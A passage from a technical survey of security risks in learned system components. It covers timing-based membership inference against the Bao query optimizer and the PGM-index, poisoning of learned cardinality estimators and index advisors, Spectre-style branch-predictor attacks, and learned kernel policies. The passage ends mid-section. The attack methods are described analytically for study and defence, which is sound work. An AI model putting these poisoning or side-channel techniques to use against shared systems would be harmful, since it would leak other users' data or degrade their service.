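In the third row, an attacker who always said "not run", without measuring anything, would be right 99% of the time, so the high accuracy of the "not run" verdicts in the lower rows is weak evidence that the measurements help.

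Even a measured precision of 1.0 would not show that the attack is reliable on rare queries. If 50 repetitions without the target produce no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a "run" verdict on a one-in-a-hundred query would be right about 4% of the time. For the verdict to be more likely right than wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to be below about 0.25%, and showing that would take nearly 1,200 repetitions without a false alarm.

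This is why privacy researchers usually report how many members an attack finds while raising very few false alarms. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) calls this measure the way to quantify a model's privacy risk and notes that it fits the "reasonably likely" standard in European data-protection law.

An 8% chance is still eight times the attacker's initial estimate, which may be useful to an attacker who can check the flagged queries by other means. In principle, the attacker could also repeat the test after several retrainings. If the errors were independent, three "run" verdicts in a row would raise a 1% chance to about 88%. But with a recall of 0.25, only about 1.6% of the queries that somebody had run would get three in a row. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because whatever caused the first false alarm may still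 be in the training data.

### Choosing the cut-off

The attacker needs a rule for each target, such as "more than 10 seconds means not run". If researchers pick the rule that works best on a set of runs and then score it on the same runs, part of its score is due to luck.

Perfect precision is more likely to arise by chance when recall is low. If training made no difference to a target's timing, then among 100 runs, 50 of each kind, the three slowest would all be "not run" 12% of the time. A rule fitted to those three would appear to have perfect precision, with a recall of 0.06. If the rule could use either the slowest or the fastest runs, the chance would rise to about 23%. Perfect precision with a recall of 0.16 is much less likely to arise by chance, because the eight slowest runs would all be "not run" only 0.3% of the time.

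Across 100 such targets, about 23 would appear to leak by chance alone, and more would if the researchers tried many candidate rules on each. The clean test is to choose each rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half.

### What the attacker has to know

To send the target query, the attacker must know its text and have permission to read its tables. The attack therefore suits people with similar access who want to know about each other's work. For example, an analyst at a bank might check whether a colleague has been looking into a particular company. Both can read the company's records, but someone's interest in the company is secret.

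The attacker also has to interpret the timings, which requires estimating how long the query takes under different plans and which plan Bao would choose with and without the target in its training data. That choice also depends on the other training queries, so the attacker needs some idea of the normal workload. A private copy of the database would make these estimates easier. An attacker who can display the chosen plan, for instance with EXPLAIN, does not need to time the query.

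The attacker also can't probe as often as they like, because Bao records each probe and after the next retraining the attacker may be detecting their own query. Until then the network stays the same, so repeating the query helps to average out noise. The attacker therefore has to know roughly when retraining happens, which varies. The Bao tutorial *Run an example workload* retrains every 25 queries, compared with every 100 in the original experiments.

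A match may also point to the wrong query. Marcus and colleagues deliberately left table and column names out of the network's input so that Bao would not have to start again whenever the database's structure changed. Two queries on different tables can therefore produce almost the same input if their plans have the same shape and similar estimated row counts. One of their test workloads had 5,000 queries built from only 25 templates. With 2,000 records in memory, each template would have about 80 on average, and one more might change very little.

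The size of Bao's memory matters for the same reason. A target record probably influences the network much less when it is one of 2,000 than when it is one of 100, but its influence lasts longer. Bao trains on a random sample of its records, drawn with replacement, so that it keeps trying new plans. A query run only once has about a 37% chance of being left out of any one retraining. With 2,000 records and a retraining every 100 queries, it has 20 chances to be included before it drops out of memory.

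Marcus and colleagues point out that one query's effect on the database's ordinary cache soon disappears, because analytical queries often read so much data. They also let Bao use the contents of the cache when choosing a plan. This makes queries faster, but another user's recent reading can then change which plan Bao picks, as well as how fast that plan runs.

Even a correct inference doesn't identify the user who sent the query. If only two customers share the model, it must have been the other one, but among several hundred users it could have been anyone. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, a 2026 paper on membership inference, argues that these attacks are a real threat only when their precision is very high and the data meet strict conditions. One condition is that the training data cover the whole population, since otherwise people can plausibly deny what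 the attacker infers about them. But the paper also accepts that membership alone can be sensitive, as with the records of an addiction clinic. The bank analyst's query is closer to that case, because the only secret is that somebody ran it.

### Reading the shape of a table from its index

The second attack, on the PGM-index, requires only that attackers look up their own keys. Schuster and colleagues showed that users could "snoop on each others' key distributions" this way.

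The leak comes from how the PGM-index finds the right segment. The index takes the first key of each bottom-level segment and fits new segments to this shorter list. It repeats this until one segment covers the whole list. A lookup starts at the top level, and at each level it predicts a position and corrects it with a short search.

The number of levels in the index depends on how regular the keys are. Suppose two tables each hold ten million keys, and each segment above the bottom level covers 100 segments of the level below. The first table's keys are evenly spread, so 100 bottom segments and one segment above them are enough. The second table's keys are irregular and need 100,000 bottom segments, with levels of 1,000, 10 and 1 segments above them. A lookup passes through two levels in the first table and four in the second.

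Every lookup starts at the top, so even a user with a single key in the table has to wait while the lookup passes through all the levels that other people's keys have made necessary. The height of a B-tree depends on the number of keys and very little on their values, so it would be about the same for both tables. The leak is therefore a risk that the model adds.

Comparing one index of each kind would not prove this, because two indexes built from the same distribution can differ in speed if the computer places them differently in memory. A sound experiment requires rebuilding the index several times for each distribution and checking whether speed differs more between distributions than between rebuilds.

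An attacker can detect a small but consistent delay by averaging many lookups. If an extra level adds 100 nanoseconds and other activity on the machine makes single lookups vary by about 1,000, averaging 900 lookups reduces the uncertainty to about 33 nanoseconds, a third of the delay. Over a network where response times vary by 100,000 nanoseconds, the same precision requires nine million lookups, which take two and a half hours at 1,000 a second. Both estimates assume that the noise is random and that the attacker knows what times to expect, for example from a copy of the index.

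### Distributions and keys

Telling two distributions apart is much easier than recovering keys. If the experimenter picks the two distributions in advance, the attacker only has to decide between them, which is a single bit of information. A real attacker usually isn't given two candidates to choose from.

Height alone can never reveal much more than that. If an index might have from one to four levels, its height reveals at most two bits about the entire table, while a single key may be 64 bits long. Height also depends on the number of keys, so an attacker who doesn't know the table's size may not be able to tell a large, regular table from a smaller, irregular one.

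The size of the index may give a finer signal. An index with more segments takes up more of the processor's cache and causes more delays, even with the same number of levels. This would fit the slower lookups that followed PGM-ATTACK. An attacker might also add keys until the index is about to gain a level, so that a small change in other users' data adds that level. Neither idea comes with a demonstration that it reveals anyone's keys.

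The information an attacker gains is occasionally useful. Keys that the system assigns in order are very regular, while keys from measurements or customers' behaviour are often clustered, so a competitor might tell from the timing that a new kind of data had arrived in a shared table, but not what the data was.

ALEX could in principle leak more detail, because the length of its search depends on the keys near the one the attacker looks up. The PGM-index searches a window of fixed size around each prediction. If it uses an ordinary binary search, a lookup takes roughly the same number of steps wherever the key is in the window. This hides most of the differences between individual keys, but not the height of the index.

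### Leaks in databases without models

Conventional databases also leak through timing, sometimes far more. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) presents attacks on databases that first find the rows matching a query and then remove the ones the user may not see. The attacker never receives the hidden rows, but processing them can still affect the response time. The attacks work remotely and need only permission to send queries. The paper also suggests that such systems leak more when their query language is more expressive.

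The paper also cites earlier timing attacks on B+-trees and on LSM trees, the structure behind storage engines such as RocksDB. So a B-tree's timing can reveal more than the number of keys, probably because an insertion takes longer when it splits a full page, and whether the page is full depends on which other keys are nearby. The paper describes these attacks as slow, recovering only a few bits of values per minute. At three bits a minute, an attacker would still recover a 64-bit key in about 21 minutes, which is more information than the height of a PGM-index could reveal.

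The leak in the PGM-index is new, but choosing a B-tree instead does not make the data private. Published attacks on conventional databases recover actual values, while the attack on the PGM-index recovers the general shape of the data.

Research on timing leaks from learned components has grown slowly since the two experiments. In a March 2026 review of attacks on learned indexes, Sato and colleagues still cited only Schuster and colleagues for a timing leak in the PGM-index. Their review also listed a side-channel attack on learned Bloom filters and many attacks that poison a model or slow it down.

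Many other learned components could be tested. Zhang and colleagues mention models in SCOPE, Microsoft's internal data-processing system, that decide how many containers a job gets, estimate row counts and costs, and choose when to save a job's progress. The result for Bao doesn't directly apply to these models or to QO-Advisor, whose bandit learns from cost estimates instead of running times. A test of any of them would need to show that one team's jobs measurably change another's running time, and then that an observer can infer something specific about the first team's work from that change.

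## Poisoning systems that learn from their own measurements

In the timing attack on Bao, other people's queries changed how long the attacker waited. An attacker's queries can also change how long everyone else waits. Many components have this weakness because they learn from the requests they serve and from their own measurements of the results, such as running times or row counts.

Schuster and colleagues point out that most research on poisoning assumes an attacker who can change training labels or rewards directly. Here the attacker can only influence what the system measures.

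### Six slow queries

Suppose a shop's database has two ways to list one customer's orders. Plan A fetches the matching rows one at a time through an index, which usually takes 2 seconds. Plan B reads the whole table, which always takes 3 seconds. A simple learned component keeps the running times of the last 100 queries and uses the plan with the lower average. On every tenth query, it runs the other plan to keep its measurements current. In normal use, it has 90 records of plan A and 10 of plan B.

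The attacker lists the orders of the shop's largest customer, which takes 20 seconds under plan A. If k of the 90 records come from such queries, the average for plan A is

(2 × (90 − k) + 20 × k) / 90 = 2 + 0.2k

Five of these queries bring plan A level with plan B at 3 seconds, and a sixth makes the component switch to plan B for everyone.

The choice then becomes harder to reverse for a while, because plan A's older, ordinary records leave the window before the attacker's do. Plan A's average climbs to nearly 8 seconds over the next 90 queries. It returns to 2 seconds, and the component switches back, only when the attacker's six records have gone. A component that never tried plan A again would stay with plan B indefinitely.

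Because the measurements are real, the attacker has to cause actual delays, and the attack takes more time than the other users lose. The six queries take 120 seconds of the database's time. The other users lose about 0.8 seconds on each of the next 100 queries, or about 80 seconds in total. A larger gap between the plans would not help the attacker, who would need to add more real delay to make the slower plan look better.

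A more sophisticated component would also learn that only large customers need plan B. The attack would then fail unless the model treated the attacker's queries as similar to everyone else's. But a model that generalises can also help the attacker, because a few queries that use few resources may change its predictions for many queries that use a lot.

### Cardinality estimators

The shop's database could choose a query plan using a cardinality estimator, which predicts how many orders a customer has. PACE, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, targets estimators that learn from past queries. The attacker knows the table and column names, sees the model's estimates through EXPLAIN, and gets true counts by running counting queries. The attacker needs only read permission, and one of the paper's motivating examples is a disgruntled employee who cannot change or delete anything.

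In the other example, a cloud company rents a database from a competitor and poisons the database's estimator to damage the competitor's reputation. If the estimator trains only on the queries of the customer renting the database, as Auto-WLM's model does, the attacker would slow down only the rented database.

PACE first infers which of six types of model it is attacking by comparing the target's behaviour with that of each type. The inference was right 87.5% of the time, and a wrong one made the attack only 8% less effective on average. PACE then trains a surrogate of that type and a generator that writes poison queries. To train the generator, it updates the surrogate with the generated queries, measures the surrogate's error on a set of test queries, and adjusts the generator to increase that error. A second model flags generated queries that look too different from normal ones.

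PACE looks for queries that make the model worse after it has trained on them. On average, this caused twice as much error as using the same generator to find the queries that the current model gets most wrong, probably because training on the true counts of those queries can correct the model's mistakes.

The error measure is the Q-error, the larger of the estimated and true counts divided by the smaller. If 100 rows match, an estimate of 10 or 1,000 gives a Q-error of 10. Zhang and colleagues also ran 20 test queries that join several tables and measured their total running time. The running times below cover five neural-network estimators:

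| Benchmark database | Average increase in estimation error | Increase in running time |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 370-fold | 1.9 to 8.8 times |
| TPC-H | 138-fold | 4.0 to 8.9 times |
| STATS | 89-fold | 7.6 to 11.6 times |

The tenfold slowdown in the paper's abstract is near the top of this range, and the average over the 15 combinations is about sevenfold. The damage came from the choice of queries, since randomly generated poison queries slowed the test queries by no more than about 7%.

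Estimation error is a poor predictor of the slowdown. IMDB had the largest increase in error but the smallest average increase in running time, while STATS had the smallest increase in error and the largest in running time. An optimiser uses an estimate only to choose between plans, so an error matters only if it changes the choice. Suppose plan A is faster for customers with fewer than 10,000 orders and plan B is faster for the rest. If the optimiser estimates 9,000 orders for a customer with 100, it still correctly chooses plan A despite a 90-fold error. If it estimates 5,000 for a customer with 100,000, the error is only 20-fold, but it wrongly chooses plan A. With only 20 test queries, a few very bad plans could also account for most of the extra time.

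PACE used 450 poison queries, which Zhang and colleagues describe as 5% of the training queries. The attacker's share of the update was probably much larger, because the attack updates an already trained model, and the update time grew almost in proportion to the number of poison queries, which suggests that the update contained no honest ones. On a busy database, honest queries would arrive in the same batch and might dilute the attack. The problem definition also gives the attacker the test queries to aim at, while a real attacker would have to guess what other users will ask.

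The attack barely affected a linear model, whose few parameters make it harder to poison but also less accurate. A user who can only read a table cannot change the row statistics that conventional estimators use, so learning from queries adds this risk. Such a user also could not poison an estimator that learns from the rows and ignores past queries.

### Index advisors

An index advisor chooses which columns of a database should have an index. Indexing every column would take too much space, so the advisor has to work within a limit, and a poor choice slows down everyone who uses the columns it left out. In *Robustness of Updatable Learning-based Index Advisors against Poisoning Attack*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested four learned advisors that could each pick up to four indexes.

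The PIPA attack starts by sending the index advisor 20 sets of queries. It records which columns the advisor picks for each set and how much the indexes help, then ranks the columns by how strongly the advisor seems to favour them. Next, it writes queries that benefit from indexes on columns in the middle of the ranking but not from an index on the top one. When the advisor retrains on a mixture of these queries and normal ones, it learns to favour the middle-ranked columns, even though all the queries are valid and all the measured benefits are real.

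Zheng and colleagues measure how much of the indexes' benefit the attack removes:

lost benefit = (cost after attack − cost before attack) / (cost without indexes − cost before attack)

In the opening example, a workload costs about 1,225,000 without indexes, 918,000 with the indexes the advisor originally chose, and 1,101,000 after the attack. The attack raises the cost by 20% and removes 60% of the indexes' benefit, although the attacker supplied only 1% of the training queries. The costs are labelled as seconds, but 918,000 seconds is more than ten days. They may be estimates scaled up by how often each query runs, so they are weaker evidence of a slowdown than the running times for PACE.

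In the main tests, the attacker supplied as many queries as the normal workload contained. The most vulnerable advisor, DRLindex, lost 96% of its benefit on one benchmark. In a separate test, the attacker's share of the queries was about 1%, and every advisor still lost some benefit. Randomly chosen queries were much less harmful, and in one case improved an advisor's performance by up to 40%.

PIPA needs more access than most tenants would have. It treats the advisor as a black box, but it must request recommendations for its own queries and measure the results. This access suits the paper's purpose of giving administrators a stress test. A tenant whose queries are mixed with everyone else's would see only the indexes chosen for the whole workload.

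Zheng and colleagues define the loss for conventional advisors as zero, because these advisors follow fixed rules and have no training data. But a conventional advisor that reads a shared log of recent queries would also put some of its four indexes on the attacker's columns. Learning makes the harm persist, because a poisoned advisor makes poor choices for the normal workload even after the attacker's queries have gone.

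### Attacks without measurements

Schuster and colleagues argue that a user could remove all of Bao's benefit by sending the same query enough times. They considered this attack too obvious to be worth testing and built the timing attack instead.

An attacker could fill Bao's usual memory of 2,000 queries in only 20 seconds of database time by repeating a query that takes 10 milliseconds. A short query takes up as much of this memory as a long one, unlike in the averages in the shop's database. But other users' queries keep arriving, so if the attacker sends nine queries out of ten, about 200 useful records remain. It would take a test to find out whether Bao can still choose good plans from those and, if not, whether it merely falls back to the performance of a conventional optimiser or does worse by choosing harmful hints.

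The same argument does not carry over to Microsoft's QO-Advisor, because it learns from estimated costs and puts its changes through trial runs.

Schuster and colleagues also discuss configuration tuners, without an experiment. A database has hundreds of settings, such as how much memory to use as a cache. A tuner replays past queries under different settings and keeps the settings that run them fastest. Someone who can run a program on the same machine could occupy memory during the replay, so that the tuner chooses settings suited to a machine with less memory.

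For example, a database tuner on a machine with 64 GB of memory might compare caches of 16, 32 and 48 GB. If another program holds 24 GB during the test, the 48 GB cache no longer fits, and the machine has to move data to disk. The tuner therefore chooses 32 GB. The program can then exit, but the database will keep the smaller cache until the next tuning. How much this slows queries depends on how much of the data they use fits in 32 GB.

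The tuner is meant to learn about the machine it runs on, so it has no obvious way to detect this tampering or to distinguish a hostile program from an ordinary one. An administrator who tuned the database by hand could make the same mistake. The attacker also has to run a program on the same machine while the database is being tuned, which is difficult if the operator tunes a copy elsewhere or limits each program's memory.

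Someone could tamper with the shop's component in a similar way. The component tries plan B only once in ten queries, so a program that slows six queries between two of those trials to 20 seconds each would raise only plan A's average. A constant load would slow both plans and might not change the choice.

Network controllers also learn from conditions that outsiders can disturb. Congestion control sets how fast a computer sends data, based on measured delays and losses. Bit-rate selection sets the quality of the next few seconds of a video, based largely on how quickly earlier pieces arrived. An attacker who shares the connection could send a burst of traffic each time a video player switches to a higher quality. A player that learns while in use might learn to associate high quality with interruptions and avoid it even when the connection is clear.

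A conventional controller would also slow down during such a burst, so that part of the harm is not new. A learned controller whose model is fixed before use would be affected only while the burst remains in the recent measurements it takes as input. The added risk is greatest for controllers that keep training during use. Schuster and colleagues list learned network routing and job scheduling as vulnerable to both poisoning and tampering, but they give no measurements for either.

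### Does retraining repair the damage?

A component that keeps fewer records recovers faster from a single attack but is easier to attack again. If the shop's component kept only 50 records, 45 of them would be for plan A, and three slow queries would be enough to make it switch plans. The damage would last half as long and take half as many slow queries to cause. With either window size, the attacker must supply about 6% of the queries in the window.

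An attacker needs to add less delay to keep the component on the wrong plan than to cause the first switch. Once the component uses plan B, only ten of its 100 records are trials of plan A. One 20-second query among those ten raises plan A's average to 3.8 seconds, enough to keep the component on plan B. The attacker would need to predict when a trial is due or send about ten queries, of which one on average would run on plan A. The slow query adds 18 seconds of delay, and the other users lose about 70 to 80 seconds over the next 100 queries.

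Zhang and colleagues tested repeated attacks by dividing 10,000 training queries into five batches and running PACE after each batch. After the first attack, which did the most damage, each new attack increased the estimator's error by a factor of 22.4 on average. Training on more honest queries therefore did not protect the model from later attacks. Training the generator took between 3 minutes and about an hour, but generating another 450 poison queries for a repeat attack took half a second.

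The tests of ALEX in *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* showed a similar pattern, since only attackers who kept inserting keys caused lasting slowdowns.

Retraining can also fail to repair a component after a single attack. Some of the advisors that Zheng and colleagues tested try several sets of indexes before recommending one. When the team poisoned one of these, DQN, with queries that favoured nearly useless columns, DQN measured rewards between 0 and 5, kept exploring, and found the best column after 320 rounds. When the queries favoured mediocre columns, the reward settled at about 10 and DQN stopped exploring. A second advisor, DBAbandit, also stopped exploring, at a reward of about 9.

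SWIRL, which normally recommends indexes without trial runs, chose good indexes again after the researchers gave it another round of training on only the normal workload. But an operator who cannot tell the attacker's queries from everyone else's would have no clean workload to train on.

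## Branch predictors as shared learned components

The branch predictor in a processor core learns from every program that runs on the core. It updates after individual branches, many millions of times a second, whereas Bao retrains after every 100 queries. The evidence is much stronger for branch predictors than for learned databases, because researchers have attacked real, fully patched processors through their predictors.

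### What the predictor learns

At a branch, a program either continues with the next instruction or jumps elsewhere, depending, for instance, on whether a number is positive. The processor predicts which path the program will take and starts on it before working out the condition, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and takes the other path.

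Many predictors keep a table of two-bit counters. A counter goes up when a branch jumps ("taken") and down when it does not, and its value determines the next prediction. The predictor can also use the outcomes of recent branches to choose the counter, but each extra outcome doubles the number of counters it needs.

In 2001, Jiménez and Lin, in *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons*, replaced the counters with perceptrons, a very simple kind of neural network. Each perceptron has one weight for each recent outcome x, which is +1 for taken and −1 for not taken, and a bias weight w0 that is independent of the history. Its output is

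y = w0 + w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wnxn

and it predicts "taken" if y is zero or more. Once the processor knows the true outcome t, again +1 or −1, it adds t × x to each weight and t to the bias weight. It skips this update if the prediction was right and y was already further from zero than a set threshold.

Suppose a perceptron uses the last three outcomes, which were taken, not taken and taken. Its bias weight is 1 and its other weights are −3, 2 and 1. The output is 1 − 3 − 2 + 1 = −3, so it predicts "not taken". The branch is taken, so training raises the bias weight to 2 and changes the others to −2, 1 and 2. The same history now gives 2 − 2 − 1 + 2 = 1, and the prediction changes to "taken".

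Jiménez and Lin found that the best threshold for a history of h branches was 1.93h + 14, rounded down, which is 19 here. Each further "taken" outcome with this history raises the output by 4, so five more bring it to 21 and training stops. If the branch then stops being taken, the perceptron will mispredict it six times before its output falls below zero.

A perceptron needs only one more weight for each extra branch outcome in its history. In simulations with 4 kilobytes of memory, the perceptron predictor worked best with a history of 28 branches, while a leading counter-based design worked best with eight. The perceptron mispredicted 6.89% of branches, 10.1% fewer than the counter-based design. Fixed rules, which don't learn, were right about 75% of the time in earlier work that Jiménez and Lin cite. The test programs differed, but the gap suggests that switching off learning would cause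 many more mispredictions.

AMD has described a variant called the hashed perceptron in its Zen processors, and Samsung engineers have described one in the company's Exynos M cores. Intel publishes little about its designs.

### One table for every program

Jiménez's *Perceptrons for Dummies* calls conditional branch prediction "a Machine Learning Problem". Programs also share the predictor. In the 2001 design, the processor hashes a branch's address to choose a perceptron. With a history of 28 branch outcomes and eight-bit weights, 4 kilobytes hold only about 141 perceptrons. Many branches therefore have to share a perceptron, and those branches may belong to different programs.

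A program can therefore poison another program's predictions by repeatedly running a branch that uses the same perceptron. In the three-outcome example, six runs are enough, and they take a tiny fraction of a second. The attacker in the shop example had to cause two minutes of real delay to change the database's preferred plan.

An attacker can also read the predictor's state. *ANTMAN* (2026), which proposes a detector for such attacks on the open-source BOOM processor, describes how the attacker first trains the shared predictor. The victim then runs a branch whose direction depends on a secret, and the attacker times their own branches to find out how the predictor changed. This resembles the timing attack on Bao.

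### Branch-target injection

A conditional branch has two possible outcomes, but an indirect branch can jump to any address that the program computes while running. The processor predicts the address with a table called the branch target buffer, which stores where such branches went before. The table counts as learned here because each entry is an estimate from past behaviour that can be wrong next time, although filling it is closer to memorising than to fitting a function.

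Paul Kocher and colleagues and Google's Project Zero independently described the Spectre attacks in early 2018. In variant 2, or branch-target injection, one program first poisons the branch target buffer, training it so that the processor mispredicts an indirect branch in another program, such as the operating-system kernel. The processor then briefly executes the victim's own code at a place the attacker chose, with the victim's access to memory.

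The processor soon detects the mistake and discards the results. But if the wrongly executed code read a secret and used it to choose another memory location to access, the contents of that location may still be in the processor's cache. The attacker can time later memory accesses to find out which location it was, and so infer the secret.

The victim's program computes the right answer throughout the attack. The predictor therefore met chip designers' definition of correctness, which covered only a program's final results, but the secret still leaked through timing. Similarly, a learned index can return the right record and still reveal something about other users' keys.

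### Flushing, tagging and avoiding predictions

One defence is to flush the predictor before the core starts running another user's code. On Intel and AMD processors, the operating system does this with a command called the indirect branch predictor barrier. The flush takes time, and code then runs more slowly while the predictor relearns. If the two delays added up to 5 microseconds per flush, 100 flushes a second would use 0.05% of the core's time and 20,000 would use 10%.

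A recent Linux change flushes the branch predictor after a virtual machine hands control back to the host. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown from this flush at about 1%. OSV's *CVE-2025-40300* warns that workloads with frequent switches slow down the most.

Another defence keeps the predictions but tags them with the privilege level that produced them, so that the kernel ignores those from user programs. Intel and Arm introduced hardware for this as a more efficient replacement for earlier software defences. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that after an update strengthening this hardware, results on standard benchmarks stayed within their normal run-to-run variation. This is Intel's own measurement, and it covers only the update's effect on performance, not the full effect of tagging.

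A compiler can also avoid predicted indirect branches by replacing each one with a return instruction, whose destination the processor normally predicts from a separate record of recent calls. The slowdown depends on how many indirect branches a program runs. *Triosecuris* (2026) notes that processors often still predict returns from the branch target buffer, so the separation is incomplete.

### What the isolation missed

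Tagging protected the stored targets but not the history of recent branches, which the processor uses to choose among them. A user program's history can still be there when the kernel starts running. In 2022, researchers used this to make the kernel jump to a target learned from a different kernel branch. The attack, Branch History Injection, resembles an adversarial input because the attacker changes the model's input rather than the model itself. *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* later found that two features meant to make the history more accurate created more ways to carry out the attack.

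Flushing was also incomplete on some Intel processors. Cybersecurity Help's *New Spectre bypass impacts Intel and AMD CPUs* describes a flaw that left predictions for return instructions in place after a barrier. Researchers from ETH Zurich used the flaw to recover a password hash from another process. Intel has issued a fix.

Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found that predictions can get the wrong tag because the predictor receives updates with a delay. If the core switches from a user program to the kernel before an update arrives, a prediction that the user program trained can get the kernel's tag. The same class of flaw broke the separation between virtual machines and the software that runs them, and let predictions remain after a flush. They read arbitrary kernel memory on up-to-date Linux systems across six generations of Intel processors, at 5.6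 kibibytes per second on one of them.

VMScape, also from 2025, exploited a boundary that the existing flush did not cover. A cloud server's hypervisor runs the customers' virtual machines, and part of it is an ordinary user program on the host. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE*, the kernel flushed the predictor when it switched between programs, but control could pass from a virtual machine to this part of the hypervisor without such a switch. The attack affected AMD's Zen processors and several Intel generations. It leaked 32 bytes per second and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes, according to OODA Loop's *VMScape*. The fix adds a flush when control passes from the virtual machine to that program, and Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing mitigations can address the problem.

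Even if the kernel flushes the predictor at the right boundary, an attacker can poison it again before the kernel uses it, as Trujillo and Yan showed in *TONTOU* (2026). The attacker schedules a timer interrupt for that interval, and the interrupt handler retrains the predictor. On an AMD Zen 2 machine with Linux's default defences on, the attack leaked 5.47 bytes per second with about 92% accuracy, and found and read the file of password hashes in five of ten attempts (The Hacker News, 2026). Linux now has a fix. Intel's processors are harder to attack this way, and Intel says in its own *TONTOU* (2026) that it has seen no real-world end-to-end attack on them and plans no new guidance.

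Branch Target Reuse, an attack that researchers in Amsterdam and Pisa disclosed in September 2026, exploits predictions that remain after the code they came from is deleted. Browsers and the Linux kernel contain compilers that generate machine code while a program runs, delete it and reuse the memory. The processor may then apply a prediction from the deleted code to whatever now occupies the same address. Root.cz's *Branch Target Reuse, nový útok typu Spectre v2 cílící na JIT kompilátory* notes that no current processor synchronizes the predictor with such changes. Any model can have a similar problem if rows or queries that a user has deleted still influence it.

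The researchers built two working exploits against Linux on Intel processors and recovered the administrator's password hash. Reports of how fast the exploits leak memory differ widely. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.4 to 5.7 kilobytes per second, while Linuxiac's *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* gives about 8 bytes. Linux now flushes the predictor when it reuses this kind of memory. The researchers also tested Firefox but did not build a complete browser attack.

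Even if the predictor's state were perfectly separated, an attacker could still train it indirectly. In another attack from 2025, a user program made requests that caused the kernel to run branches that trained the predictor for the kernel's later ones. A database model trained for a single customer could have the same weakness if visitors to the customer's website can influence the customer's queries.

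All these attackers must be able to run code on the victim's machine. That rules out most strangers on the internet, but customers of a shared server can normally do this.

### How far the comparison goes

Schuster and colleagues compare newer learned components with branch predictors and caches, citing the many timing attacks on both. The history of the defences also supports the comparison. To isolate a shared predictor, engineers had to find every piece of state that influences a prediction and every moment when control passes between users, and they missed several of each. Isolating users in a database with many interacting models could be just as hard.

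Comparing learned database components to branch predictors is misleading about how much an attacker can learn. Spectre can reveal memory that the predictor never trained on, because a wrong prediction makes the processor execute the wrong instructions with the victim's privileges. When Bao, a learned query optimizer, mispredicts, the database runs a slow but permitted plan, and its running time reveals at most something about earlier queries or the state of the database. A closer parallel than Spectre is an attack that reads the branch predictor's state, such as the one *ANTMAN* tries to detect. Spectre's leak rates therefore don't indicate how fast a learned database component would leak.

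Flushing also works much better for processors than it would for databases. A branch predictor is small, so the processor can clear it in microseconds, and the predictor starts relearning with the next branch. If queries take 2 seconds each and run one at a time, Bao would take more than an hour to refill its memory of 2,000 queries. A model trained on weeks of workload would take even longer to replace, and users would lose much of its benefit in the meantime.

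A core usually runs one program at a time, so the operating system can flush the predictor between programs. A busy database cannot flush its model between users, because their queries overlap. The same problem arises on some processors when one core runs two programs at once. For that case, the Linux kernel documentation recommends a setting that stops the two programs from influencing each other's indirect-branch predictions. The equivalent for a database is a separate model for each customer. Auto-WLM already trains a model for each cluster, but Stage's global model is useful because it combines many customers' queries.

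## Learned policies in operating-system kernels

An operating-system kernel decides which program each processor core runs next and which file data stay in memory. Researchers have begun to replace some of the fixed rules behind these decisions with learned models. One program's behaviour can then change how the machine treats the others, as it can with a branch predictor.

### How a model gets into a kernel

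A small model can run inside the kernel, which avoids the delay of calling another program. However, kernel code normally cannot use the processor's floating-point arithmetic, which most models need. Engineers can convert the model's numbers to integers, usually with some loss of accuracy. LinnOS, a research system from 2020, does this to predict whether a read from a flash drive will be slow. Its inputs are the number of waiting requests and the speed of recent requests, so any program that uses the same drive can change these inputs.

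Another approach is to run the model as an ordinary program with a channel to the kernel. The machine-learning library that Dubeyko has proposed for Linux works this way. A proxy inside the kernel sends data to the model and receives recommendations. It can apply these to a few operations, to half of them, or to all of them once the recommendations outperform the hand-written algorithm. In an emergency, such as under very high load, the proxy ignores the model. A user who creates enough load could therefore deprive everyone else of the model's benefit, but the kernel would still run its ordinary code.

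Administrators can also load small programs, called eBPF programs, into a running Linux kernel, which first checks them with a verifier. The sched_ext interface accepts schedulers written as eBPF programs, and a research framework called cache_ext accepts eBPF policies for the page cache, the part of memory that holds recently used file data. LWN's article *Controlling memory-management with BPF* reported in May 2026 that none of the many proposed eBPF interfaces to memory management had reached the main Linux kernel. A learned page cache that uses eBPF therefore needs a modified kernel, which makes it less likely to be in ordinary use.

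The Linux library is at an early stage too. Dubeyko posted the code in February 2026 as a request for comments. Jonathan Corbet (2026) replied that he had looked for documentation, and asked to see a real user of the library. Chris Mason (2026) estimated that eBPF could already provide 99% of what it offers, and wanted a working example that improved on the kernel's own decisions. SeongJae Park (2026) was more welcoming and offered to help with one planned use, in a tool that monitors memory access.

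Jan Kara (2026) warned that general channels for asking user programs to make kernel decisions are prone to deadlocks and security problems. Dubeyko answered that the model would only make recommendations and the kernel would decide when to apply them. One planned use is garbage collection in a file system, which frees space by moving data that are still valid out of partly used areas. This normally happens in the background, but Kara pointed out that when the disk is nearly full, writes may have to wait for garbage collection, which waits for the model, which may need memory that only those writes can free. The kernel would then need its own fallback. A user who writes heavily could help cause such a deadlock, although neither man described it as an attack.

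Linuxiac's *New Proposal Explores Machine Learning Assistance for Linux Kernel Behavior* reported in February that the patches were experimental and had not been merged.

### A scheduler that changes every two seconds

*Polymorph* (Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system of the same name that adjusts Linux's scheduler and page cache while they run. An AI agent wrote the system's policies in advance, along with a separate program called the tuner. Every two seconds the tuner reads system statistics and can write new parameters into memory that it shares with the kernel. The tuner does not call a language model while it runs.

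For the scheduler, the tuner measures how busy the processors are and how much processor time they spend per wakeup. A wakeup happens when a sleeping thread becomes ready to run, for example when a database request arrives. The tuner then selects one of three settings. Long-slice lets each thread run for 20 milliseconds at a time. Wake-boost uses 5-millisecond slices and lets newly woken threads run ahead of up to 16 milliseconds of waiting work. Per-socket also uses 5-millisecond slices and keeps a separate queue for each processor chip.

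The wrong setting can be very costly. Sysman and colleagues tried each one on a batch workload and on a database that shared the processors with batch work:

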